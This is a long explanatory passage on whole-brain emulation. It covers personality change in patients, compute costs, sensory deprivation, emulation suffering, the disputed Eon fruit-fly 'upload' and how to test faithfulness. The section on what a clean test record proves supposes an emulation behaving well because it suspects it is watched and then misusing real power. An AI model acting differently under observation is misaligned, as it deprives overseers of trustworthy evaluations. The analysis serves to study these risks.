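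Ethicists often treat personality change as a known risk of the procedure, but sceptics say that much of the ethical literature relies on a small number of case reports, and that few studies measured personality properly before and after surgery. Patients usually reduce their dopamine drugs after the operation, which can itself cause apathy, and Parkinson's changes people anyway. Patients and their relatives may also disagree about whether anything has changed. The evidence shows that changing the activity of one small region can alter someone's personality, but not how often it does.

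Doctors can often reverse these effects by adjusting the device, and an operator could adjust a simulated region just as easily. However, the Dutch patient's doctors knew what he had been like before and could compare the two states. If an emulation had been wrong from the moment it woke, its operator would have no correct setting to go back to.

### Where the comparison with patients fails

Each of these patients has a limited fault, and the rest of the brain can partly compensate for it, although the dementia eventually spreads. A compulsive gambler, for example, may still feel ashamed, remember what happened last time and ask for help. An emulation may have small faults everywhere, including in the circuits that would normally compensate for them.

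These faults would probably not average out, because modelling errors tend to be systematic. A modeller who misjudges the strength of one type of serotonin receptor will probably misjudge it in every neuron that has that receptor. In this respect, an inaccurate emulation may be more like a person on an unfamiliar drug than a person who has had a stroke. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still talk and reason, whereas a few milligrams of a drug can change their mood, memory and judgement at once. The faults could also combine to produce a state that no living brain can enter, and patients provide no evidence about such a state.

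Patients are also a biased sample, because somebody had to notice their problems. A person who became slightly less kind after taking a drug or having a small stroke might never go to a clinic. Clinical studies are therefore good evidence that certain changes can happen, but they probably underestimate how common the subtle ones are.

### Whether a working emulation would be humane by default

People interested in AI safety have argued about this since at least 2009. Sceptics say that guaranteeing a faithful copy could be as hard as designing a safe AI from scratch. Modellers could easily leave out a chemical reaction in neurons because they assume it only keeps the cells alive, when it also affects thought. Every emulation they made would then differ from its original in the same way.

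Defenders reply that a brain model has to be so accurate to work at all that its motives would be fairly close to human ones. The designers of an ordinary AI, by contrast, can neglect safety and still produce something capable, with almost any goals. Defenders accept that an emulation could have something like brain damage, but expect this to be less serious than the ways an AI built from scratch could go wrong.

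Critics of emulation research extended the sceptical case in 2026, arguing that humane behaviour depends on many separate features of the brain and that a project could get the features that produce intelligence right long before the rest. The cortex is relatively uniform, and builders can easily tell whether it solves problems, but it is much harder to tell whether an emulation gets angry at the right times. By one estimate, innate human drives depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, mostly deep in the brain, and neuroscientists carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. The critics admit that their examples of missing features are fanciful and that a single missing feature might not make an emulation dangerous.

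The clinical evidence partly supports the defenders. None of these patients acquired truly alien goals. A compulsive gambler wants money and excitement, as many people do, and the prefrontal patients gave normal answers to most moral questions. In the North American study, more than four-fifths of the patients on agonists had no impulse-control disorder. But "close to human motives" is a low standard, since it includes the motives of people nobody should trust with power. The defenders' argument also depends on intelligence and decency failing together, but some patients lost one and kept the other.

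The sceptics overstate the similarity between copying a brain and designing a safe AI. A team that copies a brain can compare the result with how the original person behaved, and it doesn't have to work out what good values are. The sceptics' claim about separate features is better supported, because damage to the prefrontal cortex, damage to the hippocampus and excess stimulation of dopamine receptors each affect people differently. But the clinical studies can't establish how many features matter or how much error each one can tolerate.

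These numbers matter a lot, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose humane behaviour depends on 30 features, each equally likely to be faulty, that faults occur independently, and that testers have an 80% chance of noticing each one.

| Chance that a given feature is faulty | Builds with no visible fault | Share of those with at least one hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62% | 12% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 77% |

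With poor methods, almost every build fails visibly, much as the defenders expect, but the rare build that seems normal probably has a hidden fault. Builders would also repair the faults they noticed instead of discarding the model, which can make silent failures more common. At a 20% fault rate, each feature would still have a 4% chance of a hidden fault after repairs, and 71% of the repaired builds would have at least one.

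Real faults would not be independent. One wrong dopamine setting might affect many features at once, which would make it easier to notice. Shared faults would also weaken a proposed safeguard. Some supporters of emulation suggest emulating a thousand different people so that the decent majority can restrain anyone who turns out to be dangerous. This works if the dangerous ones are exceptions, but a fault in software that all thousand share could weaken their reluctance to harm others and leave no decent majority.

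### How likely each outcome is

Early human emulations will probably show incoherence, such as seizures, delirium or meaningless speech, unless somebody prevents it. Testers would almost always notice, so an incoherent emulation is unlikely to be given any power.

A visible change in personality is also expected unless prevented. Modellers would have to guess the strength of many chemical systems from averages or animal data, and the agonist studies suggest that a large error in just one can seriously change the behaviour of about one person in ten. If an emulation had ten errors of that size, and they acted independently, the chance that at least one would have such an effect would be

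1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Friends might find the emulation irritable, reckless or oddly flat within days.

An emulation's values could plausibly be damaged without anyone noticing. Evidence from patients shows that the necessary mechanisms exist, but nobody knows how often they would operate in an emulation or how often testing would catch the damage. The emulation might be slightly less troubled by other people's pain, or learn slightly too little from its losses, but it would probably not seem cruel. It might behave much like the original person until it faced a decision in which hurting people was useful and nobody could stop it.

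## Hardware, body and surroundings

Even an accurate brain model can fail when it is run. The computer may lack the memory or speed the model needs, or the model may not receive the signals that a living brain constantly gets from its body and surroundings.

### Memory limits an emulation more than arithmetic

The 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, because nobody knew how much detail an emulation requires. Nobody knows now either, so Zanichelli and colleagues work from two reference models. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons. The more detailed one uses five-segment neurons and includes short-term plasticity. If the computer updates everything 10,000 times a second, the detailed model needs

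neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

Synapses therefore account for 98% of the computation. An H100, a high-end AI chip, can do about 67 trillion operations of this kind a second, so the model would need about 209,000 of them running at full speed. At 16 bytes per synapse, it would also need 2.7 petabytes of memory, the capacity of 34,000 chips.

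The real trouble is moving the data. A chip has to fetch each synapse's values from memory before it can update them, which for the whole brain comes to

10,000 × 16 bytes × 170 trillion ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second.

One H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes a second from memory, so the emulation would need 9 million chips, and most of their arithmetic units would sit idle. The chips also have to exchange data on which neurons have fired before any of them can start the next step.

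Newer chips help less than their arithmetic speed suggests, because memory bandwidth and the bandwidth between chips have grown more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. At these rates, arithmetic becomes about 240 times faster over a decade, but communication between chips only five times faster.

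The two largest simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, including the 2024 run at Fudan University, were both far slower than a living brain.

| | Cerebellum model, Japan | Whole-brain model, China |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 68 billion | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 5.4 trillion | 47.8 trillion |
| Hardware | 82,944 nodes of the K supercomputer | 14,012 graphics chips |
| Speed | 578 times slower than real time | 65 to 119 times slower, depending on how often neurons fired |

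At 16 gigabytes each, the Chinese team's chips held about 0.22 petabytes, less than a tenth of what the detailed reference model needs.

### The price of an hour

Most of those memory fetches are unnecessary. Cortical neurons fire only about one to five times a second, so in more than 99.9% of updates no spike has reached the synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. This cuts the total computation by a factor of perhaps 10 to 50 and removes the bandwidth problem, but the computer still has to store every synapse, so memory capacity then determines how many chips it needs.

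A 2026 estimate based on this reasoning puts the cost of running the emulation at about $40,000 an hour. Long-term plasticity roughly doubles the memory needed, to about 5 petabytes. Storing most values as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers reduces that to 3.5 petabytes. The estimate then assumes that modellers delete some of the weakest synapses, which leaves 2 petabytes. Holding that much takes roughly 20,000 chips, at $2 per chip-hour.

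| Synapses deleted | Memory | Chips (rounded) | Cost per hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 | $700 million |
| About 40% | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 | $350 million |
| About 70% | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 | $175 million |

The central figure depends on a drastic simplification, deleting weak synapses, and nobody has checked whether a detailed brain model still works without them. Weak synapses are often recent, so deleting them could plausibly remove recent memories while leaving older ones intact.

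Storing connection strengths as 16-bit numbers can cause a subtler fault. Just above 1, these numbers can change only in steps of about 0.001, so if an experience should strengthen a connection from 1 to 1.0002, the computer rounds the result back to 1. After 1,000 repetitions the strength should be about 1.2, but it is still 1. The emulation would learn from dramatic events but not from slow practice, and a week of tests might miss this. Modellers can prevent the fault by storing the variables involved in learning as 32-bit numbers, but that raises the memory needed from 3.5 to about 4.5 petabytes, which requires about 12,000 more chips.

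A commercial operator would be tempted to go much further and save money by training a much smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. By the 2026 estimate, an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed, so an hour of its work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with around $200 for a senior professional. But the smaller network would be a simulation. It might imitate the next few seconds well, but nobody knows whether it would change over the years as the person would have.

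Harmful simplification is expected unless prevented, since the Fudan model and the many frozen ones already leave out much of what a brain has.

Brain simulations have already run slower than real time. At a hundredth of normal speed, a five-minute conversation takes more than eight hours, so the emulation can't interact directly with people or robots and needs a simulated world that runs equally slowly. At that speed, finding a learning fault that appears only after a year of emulated time would take a century. Even at full speed, watching for it for that year would cost $350 million.

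Event-driven programs also do more computation when more neurons fire. An emulation connected to the real world could therefore fall behind during an emergency, when timing matters most. This failure is plausible, though a project could keep spare capacity.

### What a brain expects from a body

Experts disagree about how detailed an emulation's simulated body needs to be. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that people's movements are tuned to the length, weight and strength of their limbs, and that hormones constantly affect mood and drives. But people who lose limbs, organs, hearing or sight remain themselves. The brain also receives signals from the senses in an orderly layout, so designers would know roughly where to send substitutes. Cochlear implants already do this for hearing, and their users learn to understand speech from a very crude signal.

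Cutting off the senses altogether is more dangerous. In the 1950s, Donald Hebb's group at McGill University paid students to lie in a small room wearing translucent goggles and padded cuffs. Many had trouble thinking clearly, some hallucinated, and most quit within a few days. Expectation may have caused part of the effect. In a later experiment, people who sat in an ordinary room reported similar symptoms if researchers had first shown them a panic button.

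These students could still feel their own weight, breathing and heartbeat, and they could leave. An emulation without a body would lose all of those sensations at once, and no one has tested that on people. The students' experience therefore probably understates the danger to an emulation that gets no sensory input, and it is weak evidence about one that gets passable sights and sounds.

Most amputees still feel the missing limb, and many feel pain in it, because the parts of the brain that represented it are still there. An emulation whose simulated body had no legs, or no stomach, could plausibly have similar phantom sensations. But amputation usually follows an injury or illness that damages nerves, and a scan of a healthy person would not include that damage, so phantom pain may be less common in emulations.

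Isolation could also harm an emulation. Isolated fruit flies become more aggressive and sleep badly, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Prisoners in solitary confinement often become anxious or depressed, although many were unwell beforehand. An emulation that spent most of its time alone between tests would be at some risk, and one that ran slowly might have nobody to talk to at its own speed.

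Signals from inside the body are easier to overlook than sights and sounds. The brainstem monitors carbon dioxide in the blood, and a rise causes an urgent need for air. If the simulated brainstem received the wrong input, the emulation could feel that it was suffocating and have no lungs to relieve the feeling. Modellers who anticipated this could probably prevent it by holding the simulated carbon dioxide at its normal level. Hormones are harder to simulate because their levels should vary. People with too little thyroid hormone can become slow, forgetful and depressed, and an emulation with the level set too low might do the same even if the scan were perfect.

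An operator who suppressed an emulation's sleep to save money would probably damage its memory and judgement, even though it has no body that needs rest. Eight hours of sleep costs $320,000 at the central estimate, so an operator would notice the expense.

Many current models lack hormones and a body, so this failure is already observed. Some lasting effect on a human emulation's mood or behaviour is expected unless prevented. A severe breakdown resembling psychosis is plausible, and testers would probably notice it. They might be slower to notice a mild, permanent change in mood, or might attribute it to the shock of waking up as software.

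### Suffering in faulty emulations

All of these faults could be unpleasant for the emulation, if it can feel anything. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy, under which emulated animals "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence" (quoted in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*). Under this principle, pinching an emulated rat's tail for no good reason is wrong if it is wrong to do that to a real rat.

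According to *The Interests of Digital Minds*, any project in the United Kingdom that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods needs a licence. Applied to this law, the principle would require a licence for experiments on an emulated mouse but not on an emulated fly.

The principle works best for accurate emulations. When Ars Technica asked Sandberg what would count as evidence against consciousness, he suggested internal electrical activity that looked nothing like the real animal's. He said the equivalent of an epileptic seizure might also indicate a lack of consciousness, but was closer to something worrying. A badly emulated mouse has no corresponding real animal. It might feel less than a mouse because its circuits don't work properly, or it might be in a worse state than any real mouse can enter.

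Early versions are the most likely to be badly built. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in 2003 that the first conscious machines would have all sorts of deficits, would experience those deficits, and would have no one to represent them on any ethics committee. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that Sandberg drew on this argument in a talk and warned that some emulations might be unable to express their wishes. Chomanski (2022) describes a related worry in *Sims and Vulnerability*, that engineering errors could cause enormous suffering that researchers never notice and so never stop.

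A model could be in distress without anyone noticing. Its circuits for pain could work while those for speech did not, or it might have no simulated face or voice. Its distress could also be too brief for anyone to see, because modellers run a model many times while they adjust its parameters. A million runs of ten seconds each would add up to 116 days of experience, and the modellers would probably look only at a score for each run.

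Sandberg's main precaution is a virtual painkiller. Modellers could block the signals that correspond to pain, or leave the pain system out of the model, which would remove pain more completely than a real drug can. But emulations could still suffer from fear, breathlessness or despair, and removing pain makes the copy less accurate, so anyone who wanted an accurate one would have a reason to put it back. Sandberg also wants emulations to have a good quality of life, which may require richer virtual worlds if the first ones are too dull.

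According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg also thinks people would have a duty to care for brain-damaged emulations. It would be wrong to switch off an emulation if it would be wrong to switch off a human patient in the same condition. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes a prediction that there would be many emulated "patients" who use up resources with no realistic chance of a cure. At the central estimate, ten of them would cost $3.5 billion a year. Pausing them would be far cheaper and would stop any suffering, but Sandberg is unsure whether it would be acceptable to store a damaged person and try again with a better version.

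To avoid the problem, Metzinger would ban research that aims at artificial consciousness, while others prefer milder safeguards. A ban would also prevent the animal work that could show builders how to avoid these faults in human emulations. It seems more reasonable to start with very simple animals, keep runs short, and check the model's activity for signs of distress instead of waiting for it to report any.

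The opposing view is that emulations would have no welfare to protect. Chomanski discusses the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness may depend on the particular hardware of neurons, perhaps on how they convert information between electrical and chemical forms. A chip that calculates the effects of those chemicals doesn't contain them. If Mandelbaum is right, an emulation at the level of neurons and synapses might feel nothing even while behaving exactly like someone in agony.

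Functionalists reply that a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Many would expect an accurate emulation to be conscious but would doubt that a small network trained to imitate one is, since the network's organisation could be quite different. So even if software can be conscious, not every version of an emulation would necessarily suffer, and no current test can settle the matter.

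States that resemble severe distress are expected in early emulations unless somebody prevents them. Real suffering is plausible rather than expected, because it also requires that software can feel. Mandelbaum's view is a serious possibility, but it is too uncertain to justify dropping easy precautions such as virtual painkillers. These would be useful even if he is right, because an emulation whose pain circuits were constantly active would probably be irritable, distracted and desperate for relief, whether or not it felt anything.

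## Testing whether an emulation is faithful

Faults in scanning, modelling or hardware do less harm if testers find them before anyone relies on the emulation. Testers need tasks that a faulty emulation would fail. Moving convincingly on a screen is an inadequate test because a faulty emulation could also do it.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. Next to the fly, flickering dots represented activity in its brain. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

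Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company joined together existing pieces of software. The brain was the wiring-based model by Shiu and colleagues, and a separate model of the fly's visual system fed signals into it. The body was NeuroMechFly, a physics model with 87 joints that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The software repeated the same loop every 15 milliseconds:

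1. Events in the virtual world switched on chosen sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activated taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activated touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculated how this activity spread.
3. The software read a handful of neurons that carry commands out of the brain, including two for steering and one for forward speed.
4. Controllers in the body model turned the commands into movements, which changed what the fly sensed.

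The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model only had to supply commands such as "forward" or "left". In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into steps, and Eon's model had none of them. Eon also chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affected the body. The visual model supplied the flickering dots in the video, but it had so little influence on the simulated fly's behaviour that Eon calls its activity "decorative".

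Neither Andregg's announcement nor Eon's technical account explains the 91%. Alexander Bates, a fly neurobiologist at Harvard Medical School, complained about this in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). The number probably comes from the 2024 study by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues, in which 91% of the model's tested predictions were correct. If this is the source, the figure measures how well a brain model without a body predicted the roles of particular neurons, mostly in feeding and grooming, and not the behaviour of the fly in the video.

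Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, called the video misleading. He said that fly researchers still lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and that completing one will take years or possibly decades. He argued that in a real upload, all of the 100,000-plus neurons would be active as they are in a living fly doing the same things.

The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston argued in Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* that a script with three rules could have replaced the brain and produced a video that looked much the same. The rules would be to groom if there was dust, eat if there was sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

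The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes a related objection, that a body model of this kind hides the brain model's mistakes. If the brain model sends a noisy or badly timed signal, the controllers still produce a normal step. The virtual world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at each moment, and so no decisions to make.

The fly also had no single original. Its wiring came from one animal and its body from another, and its visual system was a template based on many repeats of the same circuit. Nobody could therefore have checked whether it had kept an individual's habits or memories.

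Eon concedes most of this in its technical account. It describes the fly as a platform for research and demonstration and warns against treating it as proof that wiring alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour. Shiu told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model". Andregg stood by his claim, saying that there are different levels of uploading. Zeleznikow-Johnston replies that by this standard the 2024 brain model would already count as a partial upload, and so would any model that includes some wiring data.

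The critics are right about the word "upload", although joining a brain model to a body in a closed loop is useful engineering. Andregg also said that the fly's success shows how much information the wiring contains. Good evidence for this comes from the 2024 experiments on living flies, and the video adds very little to it.

### Flies that play video games

In September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus released the finished map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Within days, hobbyists had connected simulations of it to the video games Doom, Super Mario 64, Minecraft and Beat Saber. Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) reports that one programmer got a simulated fly to parallel park a car after hundreds of failed attempts.

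The Doom project was among the more ambitious because it tried to use the fly's own learning circuits. According to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, Alex Wormuth's program converted each frame of the game into 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals for the simulated eyes. Whenever the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine neurons, which changed the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the fly's memory centre. Wormuth says there is no evidence yet that the fly learns to survive longer, and an earlier version failed tests of simple conditioning.

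Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, argues that demonstrations like these confirm the map's practical value because they show a mapped brain turning sensory data into useful decisions. But the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, checked the source code he could find and concluded that most of the projects don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on one song, couldn't play others, and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself, so the fly's wiring mattered little.

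The male map makes a better test possible. Google's *5 amazing visuals* describes a complete path through the map from the eye's light-sensing cells to a neuron that controls movement. Because the map includes the nerve cord, modellers could in principle drive a simulated body's muscles from the fly's own motor neurons instead of the trained controllers. If that simulated fly walked, much more of its behaviour could be attributed to its brain and nerve cord.

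### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that a realistic walk is weak evidence that an emulation is faithful. They connected a simulated fly body to a model of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. The researchers trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs, rewarding it for moving the legs as real flies do. They left the worm's own connections unchanged.

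The fly walked realistically, with normal joint angles and coordination between its legs. The worm's wiring can't contain instructions for a fly's walk, because a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons in its whole body. Brunton and colleagues think the trained network was mainly responsible for the walking, and that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's brain.

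They did not test that last claim, and in the published reviews of *The digital sphinx*, reviewers ask them to repeat the experiment with random or shuffled wiring. One reviewer points out that crawling and walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's brain may have supplied a useful rhythm. The same result might be harder to get with a task such as navigating by sight. These are fair objections to the explanation of why the sphinx walks, but the experiment still shows that a body can move like a fly's with the wrong brain attached.

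Eon's fly differs from the sphinx in some respects, but The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to connect the brain to the body. Eon says it set those connections by hand. Either way, the fly's ability to walk came from software outside the brain model.

Another reviewer asked how Brunton and colleagues could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they had not known it from the start. The general answer is that a test is informative only if faulty models tend to fail it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain brain model is accurate. Accurate models walk properly 95% of the time and inaccurate ones, thanks to their trained bodies, 90% of the time. Once the tester has seen the model walk, the chance that it is accurate is

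(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 10.5%,

which is hardly any change. If accurate models passed some other test 90% of the time and inaccurate ones only 5% of the time, a pass would raise the chance from 10% to 67%.

Testers can estimate how often a bad model would pass a test by scrambling the model's wiring and repeating the test. The neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley recommended this control in comments to The Transmitter. Shiu and colleagues used it in 2024 when testing a model of feeding, and the scrambled versions almost always failed.

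### Tests that a faulty emulation might fail

Five kinds of test would be more informative than watching an emulation behave. Each is blind to some important faults.

| Test | Faults it often catches | Faults it often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting recorded brain activity | Wrong firing rates, missing inhibition | Slow changes, and errors in circuits that were quiet during the recording |
| Responding to disturbances | Errors that cancel out under normal conditions | Wrong reactions to disturbances that nobody tried |
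| Learning | Frozen connections, badly wrong plasticity rules | Small biases that build up over years |
| Recalling private memories | A generic mind or the wrong person, large losses of synapses | Changed values, habits and emotions |
| Convincing people who knew the original | Altered humour, temper or manner of speaking | Behaviour that friends never saw |

**Brain activity.** Modellers fit the emulation to some recordings of a brain and check whether it predicts the recordings they held back. The 30-second larval zebrafish benchmark mentioned earlier uses recordings of more than 70,000 neurons.

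Scores on such tests are easy to misread because brains are noisy. Suppose only half of the variation in a neuron's responses is repeatable when a person hears the same sound many times. Even a perfect model could then explain only 50% of the variation, so a model that explained 45% would have captured nine-tenths of what is predictable. But a generic model could get the same score if nine-tenths of the repeatable activity is common to all human brains. To count as a copy of one person, the emulation has to predict that person's activity better than a model made from other people's brains does.

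Testers can also look for known patterns of neural activity. A fly's brain contains a ring of neurons that acts as a compass, and a patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. Carboncopies suggests checking whether an emulated fly has the same dynamics. This test is demanding but possible to pass, since Shiu and colleagues mention an earlier model, about as simple as theirs, that reproduced the compass accurately.

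With people, the main obstacle is getting the recordings. If surgeons recorded 5,000 neurons before preserving the brain, they would sample about one neuron in 17 million. Scans of blood flow cover the whole brain but blur together the activity of huge numbers of neurons and miss individual spikes.

Switching neurons on or off can expose faults in an emulation that normal activity hides, as in the earlier example of two matching circuits. Shiu and colleagues used their model to predict which of 11 neurons a fly needs in order to extend its mouthpart towards water. Experiments on living flies confirmed nine of the predictions, whereas guessing that all 11 were needed would have been right for only six. The model also predicted that sugar-sensing neurons contribute to the response to water, which nobody had shown before, and flies with those neurons silenced did respond less.

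Doctors could record how a person reacts to a sedative, a stimulant, a night without sleep or magnetic pulses to the scalp. Modellers would later apply simulated versions to the person's emulation. A failure would be hard to interpret because the error might be in the simulated drug rather than the emulated brain. Testers might also hesitate to try the disturbances that matter most, such as terror or grief.

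**Learning.** An emulation could study a list of words or practise drawing while seeing its hand only in a mirror, and testers could measure its progress after an hour, a day and a month. They would compare the results with the original person's scores, because people learn at very different speeds. They would also have to take away any notes or transcripts, so that the emulation had to rely on memory.

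A learning rule that is wrong by 0.1% a day would pass all of these tests. To look for such an error, testers could run the emulation at five times human speed, which would fit a year of its life into about ten weeks and cost roughly $70 million on the 2026 estimate. But its friends could not keep up with it, so it would spend most of that year in a simulated world without human company, and the isolation might change its personality even if the learning rule were correct.

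Researchers could first use flies to test whether emulations preserve private memories. They could teach each of ten flies to avoid one of two smells, then scan and emulate the flies. The person testing the emulations would not know which smell each fly had learned to avoid. If the emulations chose between the smells at random, the chance of all ten avoiding the correct one would be 1 in 1,024. No emulation has yet passed a test like this.

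Before death, a person could write questions about things that appear in no diary, message or photograph, and lock away the answers. With 20 questions and four possible answers to each, someone guessing at random would get about five right, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 12 or more. People also forget, so the person should take the test themselves some months after writing it. If they get only 17 right, the emulation need not get 20.

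If an emulation correctly recalled facts from the person's life, that would be very good evidence that it wasn't just a chatbot or a generic brain model. The test only works if nobody used those facts to fill gaps in the emulation, so the project would have to keep some of the person's life out of the training data. Recall is also weak evidence about character, because someone can remember their sister's birthday and no longer care about her.

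Friends and relatives of the original person can detect changes that laboratory tests don't measure, such as a joke the original would never have made. But the original is dead, so they have to compare the emulation with their memories, and many of them will badly want it to be faithful.

Testers could measure how reliable these judges are by including impostors. A friend might hold text conversations with the emulation, with a language model that has read all of the original's messages, and with copies of the emulation that testers have deliberately altered. If the friend accepts the emulation 90% of the time but also accepts the altered copies 80% of the time, their acceptance is weak evidence that the emulation is faithful. There is a moral objection to this method, because the altered copies might be distressed by what has happened to them. Keeping the runs short and the alterations small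 would reduce the potential harm.

### Who decides what counts as faithful

Linssen and Koene want to use functional tests to help choose how much biological detail to include. A team would decide which abilities and traits the emulation has to keep, test simpler and more detailed versions, and use the simplest one that passes. This is much more practical than including as much detail as possible everywhere.

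A project that uses test results to choose an emulation's design has no safeguard for traits the tests don't cover. Suppose it tests memory, language and reasoning but not patience. If omitting some slow chemical signal makes the emulation cheaper to run and impairs only patience, the project will omit it. A careful team would therefore keep a second set of tests that it didn't use to choose the design.

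The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out a deeper problem: calling a copy "faithful" presupposes a view about what matters. Every emulation differs from the original in countless ways, starting with what it is made of. Calling it faithful means judging these differences unimportant, and we can't determine that by measurement, however much of it we do.

People who emulate old computers avoid this problem because they have a clear standard. An emulated Commodore 64 is good enough if it runs the original machine's software, even if it doesn't give off the same heat. There is no agreed standard for emulating a person. A project that wanted a productive worker could honestly call an emulation faithful even if the original person's children would say it had lost everything they loved about their parent. It would be sensible to ask the person before the scan which traits and values they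 would least like to lose.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an emulation has passed 3,000 trials of its honesty, self-control and concern for others without a single failure. If it fails in a fraction p of such situations, the chance of a record this clean is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001.

The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If an operator then runs a million copies, and each copy meets one such situation a day, the record is compatible with up to

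0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 failures a day.

Reducing this limit to one failure a day would take about three million trials without a failure. If each trial lasted an hour and cost $40,000, the total would rise from $120 million to $120 billion.

These limits hold only if testers recognise every failure, and a selfish decision often looks like a reasonable one. If testers recognise only one failure in ten, 3,000 trials with no recognised failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100, and the million copies could fail 10,000 times a day.

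The trials also have to be independent. Restarting the emulation from the same saved state for each of the 3,000 trials would save resources, but it would be like asking one person 3,000 questions on the same morning. The emulation would be equally rested, cheerful and new to its situation every time, so a fault that appears only after months of loneliness would never show up.

Testers also cannot easily stage the situations that matter most. An emulation might behave well in every trial because it suspects that someone is watching, or because it has never had the chance to take anything valuable. Good behavior in trials that give it no real power is almost no evidence of how it would use real power. Because copies share their faults, failures might not be spread evenly at 1,000 a day. A million copies could behave well for a year and then all fail in the same week, when some new event affected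 them in the same way.

Repeated testing creates another problem. Suppose a faulty emulation has a 5% chance of passing the whole set of tests by luck. A team that builds 20 faulty versions, one after another, has a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

chance that at least one of them passes. If the team announces only the final result, outsiders will see a clean pass and know nothing about the failures before it. A public record of every attempt would help, as would testers who don't work for the company.

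People have already mistaken Eon's fly for a faithful copy because its behaviour was lifelike. Wrongly passing a faulty human emulation is expected unless prevented, because such an emulation could pass the easiest and most persuasive tests, which are conversation, useful work and the opinions of friends. Scrambled controls, sealed memory questions, tests of disturbance and long-term learning, and independent testers would lower the likelihood of a wrongful pass to plausible. The faults most likely to go undetected are then slow errors in learning and changes in values that appear only when the emulation has power.

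### Consciousness and survival

Better tests would not settle whether an emulation has experiences. Andregg told The Verge that Eon and its academic collaborators think their fly is "conscious in a limited sense" and can smell, see and taste. The fly responds to simulated sugar, but the three-rule script would respond to it too.

An emulated person's talk about its experiences wouldn't show that it was conscious, because a faithful emulation would say whatever the original would have said, including that it was conscious. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed testing whether an AI is conscious by keeping it from learning how humans talk about consciousness and seeing whether it arrives at the idea by itself. That can't work for an emulation, because it would remember a lifetime of such talk.

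The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a person's conscious experience would survive if surgeons replaced their neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour would never change, so they would never report that anything was wrong. If their experience faded or disappeared, they would sincerely insist that it hadn't, which Chalmers finds too implausible to accept. His argument is a good reason to take seriously the possibility that emulated minds are conscious, but an experiment could not confirm his conclusion, because the person would say the same things whether or not their experience survived.

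The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to the opposite conclusion. It holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical structure of cause and effect, and that an ordinary digital computer has almost none of the right kind of structure, whatever program it runs. If the theory is right, an emulation on such a computer could pass every test and feel nothing. Moving the same emulation to chips with a physical layout like a brain's might make it conscious without changing what it says.

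Personal survival is a separate question, since an emulation could be fully conscious and still not be the person who died. Some philosophers think people survive as long as their memories, character and intentions continue in the right way, and an accurate emulation might meet that condition. Others think a person is a living organism, which dies when technicians preserve and slice its brain. Both groups could accept every test result and still disagree about whether the person survived.

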